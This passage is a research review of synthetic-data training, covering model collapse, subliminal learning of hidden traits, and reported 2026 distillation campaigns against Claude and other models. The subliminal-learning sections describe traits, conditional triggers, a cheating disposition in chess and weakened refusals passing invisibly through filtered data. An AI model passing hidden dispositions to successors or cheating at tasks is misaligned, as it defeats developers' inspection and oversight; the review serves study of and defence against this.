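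Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts. They also produced some text that the original would almost never have produced, so errors were building up while variety shrank. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and this probably added to the loss of variety.

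The loss of rare text can affect a model's abilities as well as its style. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe models "un-learning" skills as synthetic text accumulates. They tested their theory on an arithmetic task and with the language model Llama 2.

### Keeping the original data

In the simplest collapse experiments, each model's output replaces the data it was trained on. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old text stays on the web when new text appears. They compared replacing the data with accumulating it, which means training each model on the original data and all of its predecessors' output.

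They can calculate the effect exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. Let the first model's error be e. If each model's output replaces the earlier data, the error after n rounds is n × e. If the data accumulate, it is

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds e × π²/6, or about 1.64e. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. These are the errors for three kinds of chain, as multiples of e:

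| What each model trains on | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last model's output, in a fixed amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| The last model's output, in a growing amount | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all later output | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

More synthetic data slows the damage, but only keeping the original data puts a limit on it. Similarly, for the normal distribution, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that if the first 100 real numbers stay in the pool, the expected variance never drops below 98% of the original, however much generated data is added.

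Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained chains of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The models' errors rose when new stories replaced old ones, and held steady or fell when the stories accumulated. Models that generate the shapes of molecules gave similar results. For models that generate faces, accumulation slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures. The language experiment shows that a chain can preserve its first dataset, though that dataset was itself written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

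### Strong model collapse

A bounded error may still be a serious problem for a developer who expects more data to produce a better model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, examined a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. In their simplest case, again linear regression, the error is approximately

σ² × d/n + p² × c²

where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of input variables, n the total number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² a measure of how far the synthetic data depart from the truth. More data reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the error stops falling at p²c².

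The paper's best-known statement is that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a figure of 0.1%. The formula gives an error floor for any share above zero, so neither number is a threshold. How much the floor matters depends on the amount of data. If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 input variables, a 1% share sets the floor at 0.0001, and the ordinary error takes a million examples to fall to that level. With a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, and the ordinary error reaches it at 10,000 examples.

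Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted plateau in small networks trained on handwritten digits. When they trained GPT-2-sized models on stories, synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data, and they expected a plateau if they added more data. They also trained models of three sizes on synthetic stories alone. The larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens but worse beyond about 30 billion, so using a larger model doesn't reliably protect against the effects of synthetic data.

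Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that errors keep growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that errors stop shrinking. A chain of models can therefore collapse in the second sense but not the first. *Position* (2025), a paper about these competing definitions, predicts that models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data will not fail catastrophically but will lose some rare material. According to the paper, it is unclear how much they will lose.

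### How much fresh data is enough

The most recent review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), recommends keeping human data in every round, recording which data came from a model, watching for a loss of variety, and returning to an earlier version if things get worse. It also advises against low-temperature sampling, which favours the most likely tokens. Earlier experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues support this advice, as errors grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

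Xie and Hu also suggest limits on the share of synthetic data: 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and 10% for medical, legal or financial tasks. These limits are best read as rules of thumb, because Xie and Hu cite no evidence for them and the research they review ends in 2025. They also describe strong model collapse as output that becomes nearly deterministic, which differs from the plateau that Dohmatob and colleagues describe.

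Turgeman and Tirer give a more exact answer for the normal distribution. In their chains, each round adds a batch of new data to the pool, part of it real and part of it generated by the current model, and the fitting procedure cannot tell which is which. The fit approaches the true distribution if and only if

Σ (real share of the batch) × (batch's share of the whole pool)

grows without limit as the rounds go on. With batches of equal size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit, so the chain eventually reaches the truth. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. If it shrinks as fast as 1/t, the sum stays finite and the chain settles on a wrong answer.

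The estimate can take a long time to converge when most of each batch is synthetic. When less than half is synthetic, the mean-squared error of the estimated mean falls about as fast as with real data alone, roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. With 90% synthetic data, it falls roughly as 1/t^0.2, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many. This may be why other work is less optimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that chains of models need more human data than earlier studies implied, and cites evidence that small fixed shares are insufficient. In experiments from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models, a type often used to generate images, stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

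Turgeman and Tirer reach a different conclusion from Dohmatob and colleagues partly because of where the synthetic data come from. In the formula for strong collapse, c², the fault in the synthetic data, is fixed. In Turgeman and Tirer's chains, the model that generates the data improves as real data arrive, so the fault shrinks. Developers who reuse an old model's text are closer to the case where the fault is fixed.

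### What each step has to add

These results suggest that a chain improves when each step adds information that was not in the teacher's output, such as test results, new human data or the outcome of a game. Information theory firmly supports this, since a student that learns only from its teacher's output cannot learn more about the world than that output contains. Turgeman and Tirer's criterion expresses the same idea precisely.

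Weak-to-strong generalization is only an apparent exception. The student does better than its teacher without seeing any correct answers, but the extra ability comes from the student's own pretraining, which is information from outside the teacher. Access to correct answers can add more outside information. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model improved by about 12 percentage points on average after training that included corrections by a weaker model with access to the correct answers. The weaker model itself contributed little, since a version of reinforcement learning without its corrections came within 2 points of the same score.

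AlphaZero is a less clear case. Its search uses computation to turn what the rules of chess imply into something the network can use immediately, but in a strict sense it adds no information, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. In a chain of models, hours of computation followed by a reliable check can be as useful as new data.

A chain can also improve briefly without anything new. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett in which a model repeatedly trains on its own noise-free predictions. The first rounds can help because they smooth away details that the model had learned too closely. Further rounds also smooth away real patterns, until every prediction shrinks to zero.

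Outside information does not guarantee an improvement either. In the strong-collapse formula, a batch that is 99% real still leaves a floor on the error if the other 1% is bad enough. Selecting the data can also do harm. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a study in which biased selection made collapse faster. For example, a test that accepts only one style of correct solution would raise accuracy but remove the other styles from every later generation.

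In pretraining, the source of the facts matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, synthetic textbook-style material often made the student worse and produced some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. Rephrased web pages, which keep the facts from the human-written originals, helped even though the synthetic text used a narrower range of word sequences.

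## Unintended traits that pass from teacher to student

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained another copy of the same model on the lists, it came to prefer owls too. A harmful disposition might pass to a student in the same way, and nobody reading the numbers would notice it.

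### The number experiment

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation.
2. The teacher does unrelated work, such as continuing number sequences, writing code or solving problems with reasoning traces.
3. A filter discards any output that mentions the trait or breaks the required format.
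4. The student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, trains on the remaining text without the system prompt. It then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher model with a preference for owls continued the sequence 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Nothing in these numbers suggests owls to a human reader.

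Fine-tuning on numbers could change a model's favourite animal even if the teacher had no added preference, so Cloud and colleagues trained other students on numbers from such a teacher as a control. They also reported that harmful dispositions passed to students, and that traits passed through code and reasoning traces as well as numbers. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested that teacher and student must share a base model.

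### What the reproduction confirmed

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for GPT-4.1. In September 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the animal experiment with models whose weights anyone can download (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*). Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, and 10,000 of these went into the student's training set. The researchers trained five students for each animal.

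The results for Qwen2.5-7B broadly matched the original ones. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. It also varied by trait. Qwen students named dogs, elephants and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen students named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control students.

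The effect also appeared, usually more weakly, when the teachers wrote chess moves. The filter checked only the notation, so many of the moves were probably illegal, which may have weakened the transfer. The reproduction did not test harmful dispositions, code or reasoning traces.

One-digit numbers produced stronger transfer than three-digit numbers, though the researchers had expected shorter numbers to carry less of the hidden signal. They suggest that having fewer possible numbers concentrates the signal. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control sequences. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

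### The digit classifier

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a much simpler network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, and its training doesn't use the extra outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

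The students never saw a digit or a label during training, yet they classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the random starting weights.

The extra outputs can carry this information because they share the network's earlier layers with the digit outputs. When the teacher learns to recognise digits, those layers change, which changes the extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights can match the teacher's extra outputs by changing its own layers in a similar way.

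### The theorem and its assumptions

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this for an idealised case. The argument is short if the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let both models start from weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step to

θ_T = θ₀ − η_T × g

where g is the gradient of the teacher's training loss and η_T is the size of the step. Let J be the table of derivatives that tells how each output on the student's training inputs changes with each weight. The teacher's step changes its outputs on those inputs by approximately

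Δf = −η_T × Jg

The student now takes one small step of size η_S towards the teacher's new outputs. Its weights change by η_S × JᵀΔf, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying this change by g gives the approximate effect on the teacher's training loss, measured in the student:

−(η_S / η_T) × ‖Δf‖²

A square cannot be negative, so training the student on any inputs either lowers its loss on the teacher's task or leaves it unchanged. The loss falls whenever the teacher's training changed the teacher's outputs on those inputs.

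The argument assumes that both models start from the same or nearly the same weights and that each takes a single small training step. If their starting weights differ, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects that difference, and closing the gap may not help the student with the teacher's task. The theorem also gives only the direction of the change, so the student might improve too little for anyone to notice.

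Real training takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first. Kitkana and Arora measured, throughout training, whether the direction that matched the extra outputs also improved digit recognition. It did in 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But two random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative, so a small but consistent bias can add up. When the researchers removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

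In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to several steps. They find that part of the helpful effect persists, but it is no longer strictly guaranteed because training examples interact and the weights gradually change. They also explain that noise worked better than real images in this experiment because it activates all parts of the shared layers, while structured images may miss the parts that matter for digits. The number of extra outputs limits how much information can pass through them.

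### The steering-vector account

The theorem doesn't explain how a language model represents a preference for owls or why some preferences transfer better than others. Researchers initially proposed that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, but preferences still transferred when those numbers were removed. Other researchers traced the signal to rare positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

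In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed that the student learns a steering vector. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. For a teacher told to love cats, the vector is

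v_teacher = average of [ h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

where h is the activations and x runs over the requests for numbers. The student's vector, v_student, is the average difference in activations between the student and the original model, with a neutral prompt for both. During training, v_student came to point in nearly the same direction as v_teacher.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors caused the change in behaviour. When they kept the cat prompt but removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations as it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers gained almost no preference for cats. A teacher with v_teacher added and no cat prompt did pass on the preference. Adding v_student to the original model made it favour cats without any training. Undoing the student's change along the direction of v_student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

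Number lists can transmit such a vector because adding it to a model has side effects. The cat vector makes the model talk about cats, but it might also, to use invented numbers, make 437 slightly more likely than 436 in a list, for no reason a person could understand. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves these side effects in the data. The student learns to reproduce them by adopting a similar vector, which also makes it talk about cats. The vector would have different side effects in a different model, so training that model on the same numbers would not give it the vector.

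This account also predicts which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the preferences that v_teacher could produce directly. For four animals, adding the vector never produced the preference, and no student acquired it. As further evidence, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) report in *Subliminal Steering* that when they used a steering vector to give teachers a preference, the vector partly reappeared in the students at the layers where they had added it to the teachers.

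A single vector doesn't fully account for the transferred preference. In Qwen, adding v_student did not reproduce the full preference, and removing it did not eliminate the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the data encode the bias's meaning and also where and how it acted on individual activations. Adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, which suggests that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the weights.

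### Why the training method matters

Many experiments on subliminal learning use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a table of weights independently. LoRA instead trains two narrow tables, whose width is called the rank, and adds their product to the original table. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 1 means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

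Feng and colleagues found that restricting a student's weight changes can make it more likely to pick up the teacher's unintended traits. They trained Qwen students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the student trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer in high-rank students.

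Feng and colleagues think that a student with many free weights can memorise the sequences individually, while a restricted student has to find a simple change that fits all of them, such as a love of cats. More data should have the same effect as restricting the student, because memorising gets harder as the number of different sequences grows. With 500,000 sequences, students acquired the preference strongly at every rank they tested, and so did the student with ordinary fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not work nearly as well for the high-rank students.

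These results settle some earlier disagreements. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models requires low-rank training and an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Feng and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent when they used 100,000 different sequences, but not when they repeated 10,000 sequences 30 times. An earlier study found that transfer peaked at a middle rank and called the effect an artefact of LoRA. That study used one learning rate for every rank, and the peak disappeared when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank.

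### Skills, triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated traits can pass through unrelated text.

In their hardest test, the teacher learned an arbitrary function that turns four whole numbers into four others. The function came from a small random network, so no model could have seen it in pretraining, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. The researchers removed every digit and every word connected with the task from both the text and the list of likely tokens that the student had to match.

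The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, and the teacher's for 92%. The best straight-line formula accounted for 27%, so the student had learned part of the function's more complex shape. Students learned this only when they trained on the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Students trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but the numbers were no better than guesses. The effect was weaker for two other random functions.

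Training on text alone improved a skill the model already had. A teacher that was very good at counting letters answered general questions, and a student trained on those answers improved its counting accuracy from 27% to 60%. In the first version of the experiment, the student's accuracy rose to 44%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

A student can also pick up conditional behaviour from its teacher. One teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Its student trained only on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for them. After training, the student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none of those with a man's name or no name.

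The most worrying result comes from a chess test in which the opponent is so strong that a model can win only by cheating. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat in every game. Students trained on number sequences that teacher generated tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from the unsteered model, or from teachers with random steering vectors, tried to cheat in at most 7%.

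A steering vector does not fully explain the learned skills. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the best vector to add at a single layer. On the random function, this vector did as well as the student for inputs within the training range, but outside that range it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. Vectors at several layers might do better, so the result is mainly evidence against a single-layer explanation.

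### Related traits

A student may acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026), Zhao and Zhong measured how training on one teacher's output changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. For instance, training on numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

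In 75% of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own. Some of these gains may be due to chance, since there were 29 alternatives. But in 56% of cases, at least one of the answers that gained more came from the same group as the teacher's, such as shades of the same colour or cities in the same region. Students first shifted towards a whole group of related answers and later became more specific. A test for only the teacher's exact trait may therefore miss much of what the student has acquired.

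### Transfer between different models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a preference can also pass between different models when the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers. They trained three students on text from a Gemma 3 teacher. These students named the teacher's favourite in 6% to 96% of answers, depending on the student and the subject, while the control students never did.

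This seems to contradict the requirement for a shared base model, but the mechanism may be different. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies found faint traces of the preference in the text, and that people and language models could often identify the preference. Any model that understands the language could learn from such traces. Number sequences are less likely to contain them, though Feng and colleagues also observed that numbers produced weak transfer between different base models.

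The risk to a successor therefore depends partly on its starting weights. If a new version is fine-tuned from the same base model as its predecessor, training on the predecessor's text exposes it to both kinds of transfer. A flagship model trained from scratch should be much less sensitive to arbitrary patterns in that text, but it could still learn from faint traces of meaning.

### Attempts to prevent it

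The most successful remedy so far is liminal training, which Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

ordinary loss + λ × KL(original model ‖ student)

where λ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The penalty keeps the student's token probabilities close to the original model's at first and gives it more freedom later.

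In one experiment, teacher models with a favourite animal wrote reasoning traces for school arithmetic problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on these traces raised the students' probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for liminal training. Students learned almost as much arithmetic with liminal training, gaining an average of 22 points instead of 23, though Llama 3 8B gained 7 points less. Gemma 3 4B still picked up some of the trait with liminal training, as its probability of naming the animal rose by 4 points instead of 13.

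Rewording the prompts was less reliable. Freezing some of the students' layers only partly reduced the transfer, and students with more frozen layers learned less arithmetic. A penalty applied late in training also worked less well, probably because the student had already acquired the trait.

Liminal training did not prevent transfer in the digit classifier. Kitkana and Arora found that it slowed the student's learning at first, but learning sped up again as the penalty faded, and the method lowered final accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Removing the harmful part of each training step worked much better, but it requires knowing what the trait is, so developers can't use it against an unknown trait.

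Liminal training succeeded even though Feng and colleagues found that penalties strengthen transfer. Most of their penalties applied to the weights. These penalties still allow the student to learn the signal through a small, simple change, whereas liminal training limits changes in the student's predictions on the text that carries the signal. But when Feng and colleagues trained students on pairs of better and worse answers, a stronger KL penalty, which also limits changes in predictions, increased transfer. They also chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each set-up, while Yanagisawa and colleagues were looking for a practical remedy. Nobody has yet established which kinds of penalty are safe.

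### Losing safety behaviour

Training on a teacher's text can also weaken a student's safety behaviour. Yanagisawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning degraded models' safety training, and other work in which fine-tuning on a narrow task led to harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks. Feng and colleagues describe a well-known example in which a model trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in many other situations.

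In a small measurement from the reproduction study, the original Qwen model and the control students declined to name a favourite politician in roughly 20% to 25% of answers. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite politician refused less often and gave more valid answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the training made the model less reluctant to discuss politicians in general. Declining to name a favourite politician is a mild form of caution, so the result doesn't show that students would also stop refusing dangerous requests.

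A student can also miss a teacher's safety behaviour because its training set contains no examples of it, as when a teacher that refuses to help with crimes is used only to generate mathematics. Subliminal learning might still pass on some of the teacher's caution if the two models share a base model, but developers have no good reason to rely on that. A student whose base model had no safety training could gain the teacher's ability without learning when to refuse.

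### Checking a successor by its data

A developer who reads a successor's training data can find false statements, insults and openly stated harmful aims. Subliminal learning shows that data that passes this inspection can still change the model's behaviour. The same dataset may have almost no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another, so a safe result with one student does not show that the data is safe for other students.

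A more promising check uses a model to search for the hidden trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) treat a teacher with a system prompt as a case of context distillation. If an inspector tries different prompts on the original model, the average loss on the teacher's text is lowest when the KL divergence from the teacher is zero, as in ordinary distillation. This happens when the inspector tries the teacher's own prompt. In principle, the inspector can therefore recover that prompt by finding the one that makes the text most probable.

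There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so Hu and colleagues first train a soft prompt, 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the words of a system prompt. They then ask the model to put the soft prompt into words, and build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the resulting text named the teacher's favourite animal. The best existing method named it in 7 runs, and seven other methods never did.

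The method sometimes identified the trait in data even when an ordinarily trained student had learned nothing from it. In such cases, a developer can use it to find the trait before a different training method brings it out. But the method was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector, and it requires access to the model that the teacher started from. It may also miss traits that no prompt can express. Dubiński and colleagues found no prompt that matched their students' performance on letter counting or the random function.

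Developers therefore also need to record which model wrote the training text and to test the successor itself. The tests need to include more than direct questions, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice. Tests also need to cover a wide range of situations, because the student that learned to reply in French would have seemed normal to anyone who never used a woman's name.

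## Training on another company's model

A company can usually learn from a rival's model only by sending it questions and keeping the replies. In 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese ones of doing this on a very large scale. If the accusations are correct, this is probably the largest attempt yet to transfer ability from one model to another through text alone. The published evidence gives far more detail about how much text the accused companies collected than about what their models learned from it.

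### The disclosures of 2026

The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed figures in February. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, and rewriting politically sensitive queries in a form that would pass censorship |
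| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic says it is highly confident in these attributions, which rest on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' output, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Lawfare reported that Google described one case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

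The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

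These add up to about 190 million, the figure usually quoted, although the periods differ and DeepSeek's covers only two weeks. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) gives an earlier count for Alibaba of nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. This count overlaps with the later one, so the two can't be added.

Many of the 190 million exchanges were not training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers its answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Some of the exchanges contained sensitive information, and Anthropic thinks the customers probably didn't know where it was going. Alibaba also had Claude help build its reinforcement-learning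 tasks and research new model designs. That kind of help could improve a student model even if it never trains on Claude's text.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made a broader accusation on 8 September in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

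### Distillation as ordinary practice

Chinese researchers have also openly described training on American models' output. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents. The Straits Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The review found that the practice had spread from universities into industry, where companies write software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the training material.

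Three of the papers illustrate the work involved. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for dividing up programming work to help train a smaller model to organise such tasks.

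A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that when the US raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese embassy had earlier called a White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Chinese government encourages distillation for factories and other industrial uses, but the policy documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

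The American companies and agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, and the companies use it on their own models. They object to rivals collecting output covertly and in breach of their terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing ones. Anthropic also argues that distillation weakens US controls on chip exports, because it lets a company with fewer chips catch up, and that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. (A student can indeed lose its teacher's safety behaviour, even when nobody intends it.)

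Training on another company's model can breach a contract without being theft. Wildeford and Bearman favour sanctions, but they write in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that whether a large collection of a model's answers counts as a trade secret is a new legal question. Just Security also acknowledges the obvious objection that American companies trained their own models on text scraped from the internet.

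The US government has mostly relied on warnings. In April, a White House memo accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US could impose sanctions or add organisations to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Lawfare doubted that the April plan would worry the Chinese companies much.

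### How much the students gained

The exchange counts show effort and suggest that the companies found the text useful. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which it probably wouldn't have done for worthless data. But the move doesn't show how much the data helped, since MiniMax might have done the same for a 2% improvement in its model or a 20% one.

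DeepSeek trained the small R1 models on about 800,000 examples, so a small fraction of 190 million exchanges would be enough for a similar project. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), all 190 million come to 190 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 36 trillion used to pretrain Qwen 3. That is a great deal of fine-tuning data, but it could not replace pretraining.

Measuring the gain would require two training runs that differ only in whether they include the rival's text. The accused companies could do this, but they have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic gives no figures, and it competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls.

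Other estimates are mostly informed opinion. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In their advisory, the agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Their objection to the cost figure is reasonable, but it does not show how much of the model's ability came from that data.

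Helen Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that public information doesn't show how much this helps them. She thought it unlikely to be the main factor. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, whereas someone who stole the weights would have the whole model. Wildeford and Bearman add that another model's output can interact unpredictably with a company's existing training, and doesn't always improve the resulting model.

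### Whether text alone is enough

A rival also may not gain much, because text gives the student much less information than the teacher's probabilities would. Having only text rules out standard on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines estimates takes far less compute than further training on written solutions.

Text is an inefficient way to learn from another model, but a student model can still learn a lot from it. DeepSeek's small R1 models learned from text alone, and in the company's own comparison this worked better than reinforcement learning. A company that can collect millions of exchanges a day can also tolerate some inefficiency.

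What the student model is meant to learn matters more. The imitation models of 2023 picked up ChatGPT's style from general conversations, but not its knowledge. The campaigns Anthropic describes focused on reasoning, coding and tool use, and training on a model's text has worked much better for skills like these than for facts.

Text access also allows training that is closer to on-policy than sceptics assume. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The student model can then learn from its own attempts, though grades give it less feedback than token probabilities would.

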